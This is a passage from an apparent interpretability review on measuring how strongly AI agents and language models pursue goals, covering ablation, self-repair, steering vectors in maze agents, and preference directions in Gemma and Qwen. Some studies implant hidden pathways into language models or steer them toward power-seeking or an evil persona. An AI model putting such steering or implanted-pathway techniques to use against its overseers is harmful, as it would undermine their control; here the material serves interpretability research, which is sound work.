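The maze network has at least some redundancy. When the researchers zeroed channel 55 alone, cheese-seeking fell reliably but only slightly. The eleven channels are only part of the mechanism, because moving the cheese redirects the agent more effectively than editing all eleven.

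A more surprising problem is self-repair, when other components compensate for a missing one. Wang and colleagues first demonstrated this in a language model while studying how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct completion is "Mary", and three attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) do most of the copying of that name to the output. When Wang and colleagues removed all three using mean ablation, the gap between the model's scores for "Mary" and "John" fell by only 5%. Eight other heads, which they called backup name movers, had taken over the copying.

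Wang and colleagues guessed that self-repair was caused by dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. *The Hydra Effect* ruled this out as a general explanation by finding self-repair in a model trained without dropout. In that model's middle layers, self-repair made up for about 70% of the drop in the top answer's score. A layer that directly contributed 1.0 to the score would therefore seem to contribute only about 0.3 if researchers measured its effect by removing it.

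Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed the same three heads from GPT-2 small, which lowered the score difference by 0.28, or 11% of the original 2.57. Removing the three heads and their eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each head alone. They find such backups by measuring each head's removal effect twice, in the intact model and after removing the main heads, and looking for the largest increases. A randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. They also prove that a completely dormant backup can be impossible to distinguish from an irrelevant component until the main components are removed.

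*Every Ablation Is a Dose* disputes that backups are dormant. It studied how four language models judge statements true or false, a task for which one or two neurons in each model carry just over half of the total effect. The experimenters weakened that signal in steps and measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the right answer. For 68 of them, the contribution was close to a straight line within the natural range:

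contribution = b + γλ

Here b is a constant, λ is the dose given to the main neurons, and γ is the slope. The slope was negative for 52 of the 68 components, which the paper calls counterweights. Suppose b is 0.5 and γ is −1. In the intact model, where λ is 1, the component contributes −0.5, which counts against the right answer. When λ falls to 0, it contributes +0.5. This increase offsets 1.0 of the damage without the component switching into a new mode. A backup that switched on only after a large loss would produce a flat line and then a jump. The straight lines predicted the response to intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of each component's range.

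This is good evidence for the true-or-false task, but it doesn't rule out dormant backups elsewhere. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads the method could reach followed the straight-line pattern, and all seven were counterweights. Researchers can detect a counterweight by making small edits to an intact model, but they can detect a fully dormant backup only after removing the main components.

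The maze experiments don't show whether the agent's network compensates for ablated channels. Gong and colleagues' method could test this by ablating the eleven cheese channels and checking whether any of the other 117 then has a larger effect than before.

### Belief or desire

Another reader of the forum write-up objected that channel 55 might encode where the agent believes the cheese is, rather than how much the agent wants it. The resampling results fit this interpretation well, since an agent that was wrong about the cheese's location would also take a different route.

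Turner replied that changing the cheese's apparent location does count as changing the cheese-seeking motivation. Turner defined that motivation as whatever part of the network's computation attracts the agent to a place that tracks the cheese, and channel 55 is involved in that computation. Turner also argued that any motivation must ultimately consist of simple operations that don't look like motivation on their own. Grietzer replied that different cheese channels seem to encourage cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions, so each may act as a gate to a separate drive.

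Turner's definition is reasonable for describing a mechanism, but it leaves open what the channels show about the strength of the goal. The agent may need a map to reach the cheese even if that map doesn't determine how often it chooses the cheese over the corner. Grietzer's point is more relevant to strength, although later layers might use several copies of the same map in different ways.

An experiment could separate belief from desire by training an agent to fetch the cheese when the maze walls are gray and avoid it when they are green. Researchers would record the cheese channels in a gray maze with cheese to the right of a fork, then insert those values into gray and green mazes with cheese to the left. If the channels encode location, the agent should turn right more often in gray mazes and left more often in green ones. If they encode attraction to a place, the agent should turn right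 more often in both. No effect in green mazes would be inconclusive, because the agent might have learned a separate map for each color.

Changing a component that set the strength of the cheese goal would instead alter how often the agent chose the cheese over the corner, while a probe on later layers would still locate the cheese correctly.

A later study of the same maze network compared what its layers encode with how the agent behaves. In a maze without walls, with the cheese put in various places, the cheese strongly affected the agent's moves when the agent was near it but had little effect from farther away. However, wherever the agent was, probes could detect from the activations whether the maze contained cheese, with perfect accuracy at most layers. In the later layers, the difference between activations with and without cheese grew as the agent approached it, especially in a layer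 near the output.

Perfect decoding is easier to achieve in an empty maze, where only the mouse and the cheese change. The study also assessed the effect on behavior from plots of the agent's preferred moves, in open spaces unlike its training mazes. The results cannot explain why the pull weakens, because walking distance and straight-line distance increase together when there are no walls. Discounting could therefore explain the pattern as well as visual closeness could.

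Still, the results fit a network that detects the cheese everywhere and uses its later layers to set how much the cheese affects the next move. In that case, ablating the eleven channels halfway through the network would remove some information about the cheese but leave those later computations intact.

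## Steering maze agents by editing activations

Steering increases or decreases a component instead of removing it. The maze agent's two main steering vectors each work in only one direction. If steering directly changed the strength of a goal, it should make the agent pursue the goal more in one direction and less in the other.

### The cheese vector

To make a cheese vector, Mini and colleagues take two images of the same maze with the mouse on its starting square, one with cheese and one without. They run the network on both and subtract the activations at the layer that contains the eleven cheese channels:

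v = a(maze with cheese) − a(same maze without cheese)

The result has one number for each activation in the layer. As the agent moves through that maze, they add the vector at every step, multiplied by a coefficient α:

a′ = a + αv

With α = −1, the edit subtracts the vector v. When the mouse is on the starting square, this leaves exactly the activations of the maze without cheese. Once the mouse moves, the activations change but v stays the same, so subtracting it no longer removes exactly the effect of the cheese. Suppose the layer had only two activations, and v was (1, 1). If cheese changed them from (3, 0) to (3.5, 2) when the mouse was on a later square, subtracting v would give (2.5, 1) instead of (3, 0).

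The researchers tested the cheese vector at the decision squares of 100 mazes. According to the project's forum write-up, subtracting it lowered the median probability of moving toward the cheese from 0.81 to 0.03, a drop of 4.93 in log-odds (from 1.45 to −3.48). Adding the vector had no noticeable effect. As a control, the researchers added random numbers of about the same size, which made the agent's moves incoherent, so subtracting the cheese vector does something more specific than disturbing the network.

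Adding the vector probably fails because of a limit inside the network. The probability scale had room for an increase, since a rise from 0.81 to 0.95 would be a shift of 1.49 in log-odds, and mazes where the agent rarely chose the cheese had even more room. Suppose later layers respond to a cheese signal only up to a value of 1, an effect called saturation, and visible cheese already produces a signal of 1. Subtracting the vector lowers the signal to 0 and eliminates the response, while adding it raises the signal to 2 and changes nothing. A researcher who tried only addition would conclude that the vector had nothing to do with cheese-seeking, and one who averaged the sizes of the two effects would report about 2.5, which matches neither effect.

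Peli Grietzer suggested that the vector controls whether the network detects cheese at a particular place. Subtracting it would then hide the cheese, and adding it would be redundant when the cheese is already visible. If this is right, the vector from one maze should also work in a maze with different walls, as long as the cheese is in the same place, and it did. It often worked when the cheese was within about two squares of the original position, but usually not when the cheese was farther away. In two of the mazes shown, subtracting the vector had the same effect as deleting the cheese from the image. In a third it didn't, so "hiding the cheese" only approximately describes what subtracting the vector does.

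This dependence on location affects any average over mazes. If cheese were equally likely to be on any square of the 25-by-25 grid, it would be within two squares of a given position, horizontally and vertically, in at most 4% of mazes (25 of 625 squares). A single cheese vector that lowered the log-odds by 4.93 in those mazes and had no effect in the others would lower them by only 0.2 on average. The 100-maze test avoided this problem by computing a new vector for each maze. Its result is close to the effect of deleting the cheese, which is a reasonable measure of how much visible cheese matters at these forks. The belief-or-desire objection still applies, however.

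Turner repeated the subtraction on Langosco and colleagues' other networks. It worked in every network whose agent took detours to reach cheese, although the n = 2 agent did so too rarely for a clear result. In the n = 14 network, subtraction made the agent weakly avoid the cheese, and Turner suggested that a smaller coefficient might be better. The same coefficient may therefore not have the same effect in different networks.

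In the n = 6 network, *adding* the vector did increase cheese-seeking in the maze Turner tested. This does not show that the network has a stronger cheese goal than the n = 5 network, because the n = 5 network may saturate sooner and one maze is too little evidence to compare them.

### The top-right vector

Grietzer also noticed that the agent was more likely to head for the top right when the maze had an open path closer to the extreme corner of the grid. Turner used this to make a second vector. One image shows the original maze, and the other shows the same maze with an added path to the corner. The mouse is on its starting square in both, and the cheese doesn't move. The top-right vector is the activations for the maze with the added path minus those for the original. (The formula in the main text of Mini and colleagues' paper reverses the subtraction and omits the cheese from one maze,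 but the appendix gives the same order as Turner.)

Adding this vector made the agent more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it didn't make the agent less likely to do so. Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks the priority of going to the corner, and that adding the vector raises this priority. However, the unedited agent already favors the corner in many mazes, so it should be possible to lower this priority.

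A reader of Turner's post suggested an explanation for both vectors. Adding the top-right vector creates the appearance of a path to the corner, while subtracting it has no effect because there was no path to remove. To test this, researchers could subtract the top-right vector in mazes that do have a path to the corner, and add the cheese vector in mazes without cheese. If the explanation is right, both edits should work. Researchers should measure the effects at forks away from the starting square, because at that square both edits would work by simple cancellation.

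The size of the coefficient matters as well as its sign. In one maze, Turner found that a coefficient of 0.5 had a minor effect and that 1 strongly attracted the agent to the corner. Coefficients of 5 and 10 did not clearly strengthen the attraction. At 20, the agent became much more likely to move down or left, away from the corner. A single slope therefore cannot summarize the response, because the slope would be positive between 0.5 and 1, roughly zero between 1 and 10, and negative between 10 and 20.

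The top-right vector transfers between mazes more easily than the cheese vector, but it also seems to carry information about location. When Turner took it from a very small maze and added it in a larger one, the agent went to the center. The agent may have gone there because small mazes sit in the middle of the image with walls around them, so the corner of a small maze is near the center of a large one.

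Adding the top-right vector and subtracting the cheese vector at the same time produced both effects. Turner describes the effects as roughly additive. This is only limited evidence that the two goals influence behavior separately, because at a decision square both edits push the agent the same way, toward the corner and away from the cheese. A stricter test would combine edits that push in opposite directions and check whether their shifts in log-odds add up. This test is hard to run with these vectors because neither reliably pushes the n = 5 network toward the cheese.

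### Retargeting with one activation

Mini and colleagues could also steer the agent toward a place they chose. Channel 55 has high values that mark the cheese's location, so they set one activation in that channel to +5.5 and left the rest of the layer unchanged. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. At other times it ignored the edit, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese.

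To measure how well this worked, they needed a score that didn't automatically fall for distant targets. They used the normalized path probability, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct path to a target. For a path of t steps, it is:

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

If the probabilities of the four moves on a path are 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, their product, 0.36, is the probability that the agent takes the direct path without a wrong move or pause. The normalized path probability is the fourth root of this product, 0.78. A path with a probability of 0.9 at every step would score 0.9 whether it had 5 steps or 30, although the agent would complete the longer path far less often.

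The normalized path probability can be high on a long path even when the agent usually takes the wrong branch at a decisive fork. Suppose the agent takes the branch toward the target with probability 0.05 and makes every other correct move with probability 0.95. The score is 0.46 for a 4-step path but 0.82 for a 20-step path, even though the agent almost always takes the wrong branch in both. The measure is therefore better for comparing how well edits guide the agent over whole paths than for judging which goal is stronger.

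Mini and colleagues removed the cheese from 100 mazes and targeted each open square in turn. On 13-by-13 mazes, editing channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all eleven cheese channels gave 0.695. This difference would compound over many steps. If every move's probability equaled the average score, the agent would complete a 10-step path 1.3% of the time with the channel 55 edit and 2.6% with the eleven-channel edit.

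The second edit set one activation in each of 11 channels to +1.0, whereas the single-channel edit set one activation to +5.5. The second edit was larger by the sum of its new values (11 versus 5.5) but smaller by their length as a vector (3.3 versus 5.5). Mini and colleagues had tuned the sizes of both edits to make retargeting work better, so the scores reflect well-chosen edits rather than edits of a standard size.

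Retargeting was less effective for squares farther from the agent's usual path from the bottom left to the top right. In the project's plot for an edit to seven of the channels, the average score fell from about 0.9 on the path to below 0.3 at 25 steps away. Some of this decline would occur without any edit, because the agent rarely visits distant squares. Mini and colleagues therefore divided the edited score by the unedited one. This ratio also tended to fall with distance but stayed above 1, so the edit helped at every distance. These mazes contained no cheese, so the edit mainly had to overcome the agent's tendency to go to the top right.

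Dividing by the unedited score also helps explain how the agent could be harder to retarget in small mazes, which was Turner's impression, even though its average score after editing was higher there. Most squares in a small maze are close to the agent's usual path, so it may score well before anyone edits the network.

Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, which Mini and colleagues attribute to cheese-tracking mechanisms outside the eleven channels. Another possible reason is that real cheese changes all the activations consistently, while the edits create a combination the network may never have encountered in training. The gap between the scores therefore doesn't measure how much of the cheese goal the eleven channels carry.

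### An agent with several targets

The cheese agent has channels that mostly track one object. A 2026 study found a different arrangement in the key-collecting agent described earlier, which plays a game called Heist. The agent must collect blue, green and red keys, in that order, to open the locks between it and a gem. The agent's network has 5 convolutional layers, compared with 15 in the cheese agent's.

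The steering tests used the cross-shaped maze, where the unedited agent chose the blue key first about 93% of the time. The maze had no locks, so the agent could go straight to any of the three keys or the gem. Their positions varied between trials.

The author then added the same number, or offset, to every activation in one layer. An offset of +4.8 in a late layer made the agent choose the green key 94% of the time. Negative offsets favored the red key, but the agent chose it at most 52% of the time, at an offset of −5.8. The agent could still navigate, though it more often failed to collect anything when the offsets were extreme.

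The author suggests that the red key was harder to promote because it always came last in training. Results from other layers don't support a simple ranking in which the agent's goal of getting the red key is weaker than its goal of getting the green one. In an earlier layer, the agent chose the red key 75% of the time with an offset of +0.30, which has the opposite sign and is about one-nineteenth of the size. The highest rate for the gem was 50% in the first layer, 12% in that earlier layer and 3% in the late one. These differences reflect which layer the researcher edits as well as what the agent tends to pursue.

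The way activations change during a game may explain why offsets work. Activations are strongly negative in the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit, and they rise to near zero once it has collected the object there. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 at the start of a game to −0.8 near the end. A positive offset at the start therefore makes the activations look like those from later in the game, when the blue key is gone and the green key is next. If this explanation is right, the offset changes the network's information about its progress and doesn't strengthen a desire for green keys.

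For that channel, an offset of +4.8 would raise the starting average to −7.8, within the range seen during the game. An offset of −5.8 would lower it to −18.4, outside that range. The author is unsure why negative offsets lead the agent to the red key.

The agent went to the remaining arm every time when the author held the activations for the other three arms of the cross at zero, which was the clearest result. This was a more natural edit, since zero is a normal value in this network and resembles the value for regions the agent has finished with. The agent avoided the zeroed regions whichever object was in them, and editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce this effect every time. The edit controls where the agent goes, but its perfect success rate doesn't measure how strongly the agent pursues any particular object.

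To learn how the network represents the objects, the author recorded activations along a fixed route and changed only the object at the end. The same channels responded to the keys and the gem, but at different levels. Their average activations rose and fell almost in parallel, with mean correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 in two layers. The objects also shared features in sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as a larger set of features to try to separate mixed signals.

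Researchers can edit the cheese agent's cheese channels and measure how much its cheese-seeking changes. This is harder to measure when objects share channels, because raising an activation may switch the agent from one target to another instead of strengthening its pursuit of either. The most informative summary is then a curve for each object, showing how often the agent chooses it at each activation offset. It isn't clear that having several objects causes this sharing, since the two agents also differ in their training and number of layers.

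Activation steering can also fail when an agent is able to pursue the target goal. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* studied a transformer with about 5 million parameters that played Craftax, a survival game similar to Minecraft. Probes accurately predicted various goals from its activations, but probes given only the network's observations did equally well. Steering with the vectors learned by the activation probes didn't make the agent pursue other goals.

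The researchers succeeded when they fine-tuned copies of the agent on new rewards, such as for killing cows, and transplanted some of the changed weights into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough for the agent to perform as well as the fine-tuned copies. The failure of steering was therefore not evidence that the agent lacked the ability to pursue these goals. But the transplants don't show that the goals were strong beforehand, because fine-tuning had strengthened the relevant behavior.

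### Activations outside the natural range

Many of these edits set activations to values that the network doesn't normally produce. In the key-collecting agent, the author also set one location in one channel to a range of values. Different values drew the agent to different objects, but most of the successful ones were well beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activations. The author therefore cautions that these edits reveal structure in the network's weights but don't reproduce its ordinary behavior. The experiment with zeroed regions is better evidence of how the network normally chooses.

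The +5.5 edit to the cheese agent has the same problem, because channel 55 normally reaches only about 0.6. On the dose scale from *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, changing the activation at a location without cheese to the value for real cheese is a dose of −1, and changing it to +5.5 is a dose of −13.25. The eleven-channel edit uses +1.0, which is a dose of −2 and much closer to what the network encounters. Dividing the effect of the +5.5 edit by its size would give the effect of a natural change only if the response were linear over this whole range, an assumption that fails badly for the top-right vector.

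Unnatural activations are hard to avoid when steering. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that adding a random steering vector to a language model's activations will almost surely produce a state that no prompt could produce. But the proof only rules out exact matches, so a steered state could still be extremely close to a natural one and have the same effect. Steering with a vector made from a model's own activations can also produce a natural state exactly, as the cheese vector does on the starting square.

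Grant and colleagues emphasize that whether an unnatural state matters depends on the claim. The agent's behavior is enough to support the claim that an edit can redirect it. But for an edit to reveal how strongly a goal influences ordinary behavior, it also has to work through the mechanism the network ordinarily uses.

Measuring how far an edited state is from natural ones may not settle this. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, but editing the models' activations could activate them. Liu and Chen could switch the pathways off, so they knew which edits had produced the expected answer only because of a hidden pathway.

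They then checked whether edits that succeeded through a hidden pathway were farther from natural activations than other successful edits. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", the hidden-pathway edits tended to be closer. Two standard distance measures ranked them as farther away in only 21% to 46% of comparisons, depending on the model and the type of pathway, while guessing would give 50%.

Liu and Chen's test of the later layers worked better. They restricted each neuron there to the range of values it takes in unedited runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. When hidden pathways pushed individual neurons outside their usual range, the test ranked hidden-pathway successes above other successes in 82% to 100% of comparisons. The test was much less reliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination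 of values was unusual.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on neurons outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did for one type of edit on a grammar task, but Liu and Chen had deliberately prevented that edit from using the model's main signal for the answer. Edits that work through the wrong mechanism may therefore be rare in ordinary use, although the test can miss edits that involve only unusual combinations of neuron values.

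Researchers could run a similar test on the maze agent by setting channel 55 to +5.5 at a target square and restricting later activations to the ranges they have when real cheese is there. If the agent still went to the target, the edit would probably be working through the same mechanism as real cheese. If the effect disappeared, the edit's success would be weak evidence of how strong the cheese goal is.

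## Steering language models along a preference direction

The branch a maze agent takes at a fork shows which of its goals is stronger. Researchers get similar evidence from a language model by asking it to choose between pairs of options thousands of times, then turning the choices into one score per option. They can then look for a direction in the model's activations that tracks these scores, and steer the model along it.

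### From choices to utilities

Mazeika and colleagues fit a random-utility model, which assumes that an option's value to the language model varies somewhat from one question to the next. The value of option x follows a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), independently of the other options. The language model chooses x over y when x's value happens to be higher, which has probability:

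P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and the means are the options' utilities. Brown and Young's scores for maze agents work much the same way, but they use a logistic curve and have no separate variances.

Suppose the options are writing a poem, fixing a program and filling in a form, with utilities of 1.5, 0.5 and 0. If each has a variance of 0.5, the square root is 1, and the probabilities are:

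| Pair | Gap in utility | Probability of choosing the first |
|---|---|---|
| Poem or program | 1.0 | 0.84 |
| Program or form | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Poem or form | 1.5 | 0.93 |

Researchers work backward from the observed choices, looking for the means and variances that make them most probable. Only the gaps between utilities matter, because adding the same number to every utility leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the variances are equal, the choices in the top two rows determine both gaps, and the choices between the poem and the form test them. If the language model chose the poem over the form only 60% of the time, no utilities would fit all three rows.

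Language models sometimes favor an option because of its position. Mazeika and colleagues therefore ask every question in both orders and pool the answers, so a model that always answers "A" counts as choosing each option half the time. They interpret such answers as expressing indifference. For example, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when the options were a car and $3,000, but it chose the money in both orders at $10,000 and the car in both orders at $1,000. Pooling the two orders also made the fitted utilities better at predicting choices left out of the fit. But a pooled 50% could equally come from a model that ignored what the options said. Checking that the answers change when an option's value changes, as they do in this example, helps rule that out.

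### What the utilities measure

A fitted utility summarizes how often a model picks an option when it has to choose between two. Some evidence suggests that utilities also predict answers to open questions. Mazeika and colleagues asked models questions such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether models put more effort into getting outcomes they rank highly. Zhou and Ackerman fitted utilities for seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. They told each model that if its text won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which was either high or low in that model's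 ranking.

Other language models judged the texts without seeing the promised outcomes, and chose the text written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). The writers could have done better, since texts written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons. Offering a harmful outcome made their texts worse than offering none, so they weren't simply ignoring the offer. A utility can therefore predict choices very well and have no detectable effect on effort. The same result might occur if the models didn't treat the promise as real, though the effect of harmful outcomes makes this less likely.

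Other critics dispute that a model assigns each option a single utility. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven models compare 50 items in each of four tasks. In nearly every case, the choices were more inconsistent than a single ranking with random noise could explain, and keeping the wording and the order of the options constant didn't remove the inconsistency. In a set of moral dilemmas, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

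Their statistical test assumes that noise has the same distribution for every option, an assumption that Mazeika and colleagues' model does not make. Unequal variances can explain some inconsistencies. If the form in the example above had a variance of 3.5, the poem would beat the form only 77% of the time, less often than the poem beats the program, even though the form has the lowest utility. But unequal variances can't explain a cycle like the one with the athlete, because in any pair, the option with the higher mean wins more than half the time.

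Chawla and colleagues propose that each answer comes from one of several consistent rankings, drawn at random. The effective number of rankings ranged from 1 to almost 5, depending on the model and the task. It was about four when DeepSeek-R1 14B compared the half-lives of isotopes, where the right answer is a matter of fact, so a high number doesn't necessarily mean that a model has several sets of values.

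Evidence on how much utilities depend on the way the question is asked is also mixed. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Mazeika and colleagues found high correlations between utilities measured in different languages, with different wordings and labels, and after long passages of unrelated code. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports large inconsistencies that depend on the form of the question and the choice of model. It adds that people are inconsistent too, so human inconsistency is a useful benchmark. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) raise the same problem for surveys of models' cultural values, whose results may reflect the survey's design as well as the model.

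### A direction that predicts choices

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had models choose which of two tasks to carry out, which made the choices more like behavior. They used 6,000 tasks, including ordinary chat requests, math problems and harmful requests, and fitted a utility for each task.

They then trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from the residual stream at the marker that ends the user's turn:

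predicted utility = w·x + b

Here x is the vector of activations, b is a constant, and w, which the researchers call the preference vector, holds one weight for each activation. They fitted the probe on 4,000 tasks, used 1,000 to tune it and tested it on the remaining 1,000. Its predictions correlated with the measured utilities at about 0.87 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 in Qwen-3.5-122B, accounting for 75% and 89% of the variation. On topics left out of training, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87.

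A probe could predict a model's choices without detecting a preference. If a model dislikes harmful requests, anything that identifies a harmful request will help predict its choices. As a baseline, Gilg and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate model that represents what a text is about. This probe predicted the utilities less well, and the gap widened on new topics. But it was trained on the same utilities, so it may also have picked up some of what makes a task attractive.

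Changing the preference while keeping the task fixed is a stricter test. When the prompt included sentences such as "you adore cheese", changes in the probe's scores for cheese-related tasks correlated at about 0.95 with changes in the models' choices. In another test, the researchers changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography to give the model a new interest. On Gemma, the probe ranked the matching task first of 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons. The probe therefore detects more than the task's content, but these results don't show whether the model uses the direction to choose.

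### Steering both tasks or one

Gilg and colleagues added the preference vector to Gemma's activations at the words of one task and subtracted it at the words of the other. They expressed the steering strength as a fraction of the average activation norm at the steered layer, which also gives a common unit across models.

At layer 23, changing the push from −6% to +6% raised the probability of choosing the steered task from about 0.01 to about 0.99, a shift of 9.2 in log-odds. Pushing equally hard along random directions had no effect. The test used 150 pairs of tasks, and the shift was about as large when one task was harmful and the other benign. The researchers picked layer 23 because steering had worked best there in an earlier test, and they chose the 6% limit after seeing the results of the main test, so these figures come from favorable settings.

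The two tasks receive opposite pushes, so the pushes differ by 12% of the norm. When the researchers steered only one task, the probability that Gemma chose it changed by only about 0.5 over the whole range. When both tasks were benign, almost all of that change was a decrease. A strong negative push made Gemma always choose the other task, while a positive push raised the steered task's probability only slightly.

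Gilg and colleagues suggest that the cause is saturation, which could also explain why the maze agent's cheese vector works in only one direction. If two benign tasks already score as high as the later layers can distinguish, lowering one score creates a difference between them, but raising it doesn't. Steering the two tasks in opposite directions avoids this problem because it always lowers one score.

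Two other results support this explanation. When a pair included a harmful task, which Gemma normally scores lower, steering one task worked about equally well in both directions. When a prompt gave Gemma an evil persona, which values benign tasks less, steering a benign task upward raised the probability of choosing it over another benign task to more than 0.7. The relative strength of upward and downward steering therefore depends on the choice of tasks and is not a fixed property of the vector. This is why an earlier sample with more benign pairs had suggested that downward steering was generally two to three times as strong.

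The same method failed on Qwen. In a pilot with ten pairs, steering both tasks changed the choice probability by at most 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma, although the probe was more accurate in Qwen. Increasing the steering strength to as much as twice the activation norm barely helped. Qwen processes each piece of text with only some parts of its network, which may make steering at one layer less effective. A probe's accuracy at reading preferences from a direction therefore does not indicate how well steering along that direction will change them.

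### One direction under different personas

Gilg and colleagues also used the evil persona to test whether the direction stands for a fixed goal such as avoiding harm. They paired 500 harmful requests with benign ones on the same topics, put a compliant response after each, and read the probe at the end of the response. In Gemma, harmful tasks scored 4.52 lower than benign ones with no persona prompt, but 1.15 higher under the evil persona. With the text encoder, harmful tasks scored lower in both cases, by 3.23 without the persona and 1.01 with it.

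The sign changed in only one of four results, at the end of the response in Gemma. At the end of the user's request in Gemma, and at both positions in Qwen, the evil persona narrowed the gap without reversing it. The dependence on context is well supported, but the complete reversal was the most extreme of the four results.

The vector learned without a persona prompt also controlled Gemma's choices under the evil persona and five others. Steering both tasks moved the probability of choosing the steered task from about 0.05 to about 0.95 on average. Steering could also make the evil persona choose a benign task over a harmful one, so the vector doesn't simply make Gemma follow its persona prompt more closely.

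The direction therefore differs from the maze agent's cheese channels, which track one object. It seems to carry a score that the model can attach to any task, and raising the score makes the model choose that task. If so, the steering effect measures how strongly choices respond to the score. A goal of avoiding harm would appear as a difference in score between harmful and benign tasks, and that difference depends on the persona. Averaging Gemma's results across the two personas puts harmful tasks 1.69 below benign ones, which doesn't describe the model under either persona.

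Steering on open-ended questions, where the model doesn't choose between tasks, supports this interpretation. Pushing along the vector raised a judge's rating of how evil the evil persona was from 3.14 to 4.9, but left the default persona's rating at the bottom of the scale. The same push can therefore promote opposite goals, depending on which persona is active.

Different personas share only part of this mechanism. The probe's scores correlated with the evil persona's utilities at 0.24, which accounts for only about 6% of their variation. The default persona's utilities correlated with the evil persona's at −0.15, so the probe still captured more than the default persona's preferences. When the researchers instead trained a sadistic persona into Qwen's weights, a probe from the default model didn't predict that persona's preferences at all (r = −0.10). A direction that works under several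 prompts may therefore stop working after further training.

### How the effect changes with the dose

The size of a steering effect also depends on the steering strength. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, using traits such as power-seeking. For each prompt, they took two matching responses, one showing the trait and one showing its opposite, and calculated the log-odds of the first against the second. The log-odds changed almost linearly at low steering strengths and leveled off at higher ones.

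They also measured the combined probability of the two responses to gauge whether the model could still write a sensible answer. They call this "utility", but it is unrelated to the utilities above. It was highest with almost no steering and fell as the steering got stronger in either direction.

Their explanation is that steering has two effects. It moves the activations toward the trait, and it also moves them away from the region where the rest of the network can interpret them reliably. For a positive push of size m, the model they propose is:

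log-odds = (αm + β) × D(m) + b

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−p)

α is how well the steering vector lines up with the preference, β is the contribution of the unsteered activations, and b is a constant. D(m) is a validity factor between 0 and 1. It is highest at m₀, L sets how far the push can go before validity drops, and p sets how steeply it drops. Negative pushes have their own values of m₀, L and p.

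As an example, let α be 1, β, b and m₀ be 0, L be 100, and p be 1.

| Push (m) | Validity, D(m) | Log-odds | Log-odds per unit of push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 4.00 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 5.00 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 4.00 | 0.20 |
| 40 | 0.06 | 2.35 | 0.06 |

Pushes of 5 and 20 have the same effect. For very large pushes, the steering term is proportional to m^(1−2p), so it levels off if p is 0.5 and shrinks toward zero if p is higher.

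The formula fitted the measurements well, with an R² above 0.95 in most cases and 0.83 in the worst, which is good evidence for the shape of the curve. The fit is weak evidence for the explanation, though, because the formula has nine adjustable parameters across both directions and could fit many smooth curves that rise and then flatten or fall. Saturation in the later layers could also bend the curve.

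The slope near zero is the most useful part of the curve for measuring strength, because the model still writes normally there and the slope hardly depends on the size of the push. The effect at the largest usable push better shows how much control a researcher can get. If log-odds changed at a constant rate over the range that Gilg and colleagues tested, a push of 1% would move an even choice to a probability of 0.68. Reporting that figure instead of 0.99 would make the same vector's effect seem much smaller.

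### Inputs that move the wrong way

An average curve can hide large differences between inputs. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) trained steering vectors for 36 behaviors in Llama 2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model. Each vector was the average difference in activations between answers that showed the behavior and answers that didn't. Braun then measured how each vector changed the log-odds of the answer showing the behavior on 500 new prompts per behavior.

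The average effect across behaviors was positive, but steering moved about a third of the inputs in the wrong direction. This share ranged from 3% to 50%, depending on the behavior. It was around half for the six behaviors hardest to steer, and some versions of the vectors had a negative average effect.

Two properties of the training activations predicted how reliable a vector would be. One is whether the activation differences between paired answers point in the same direction as their average. If the differences for two pairs are (1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6), the average is (0.1, 0.3), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 to each, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Adding this average to either input's activations is unlikely to have the same effect as adding that input's own difference.

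The other predictor is how well the two kinds of answers separate along the steering vector. Braun measured this with the discriminability index:

d′ = |mean₁ − mean₂| / √((variance₁ + variance₂)/2)

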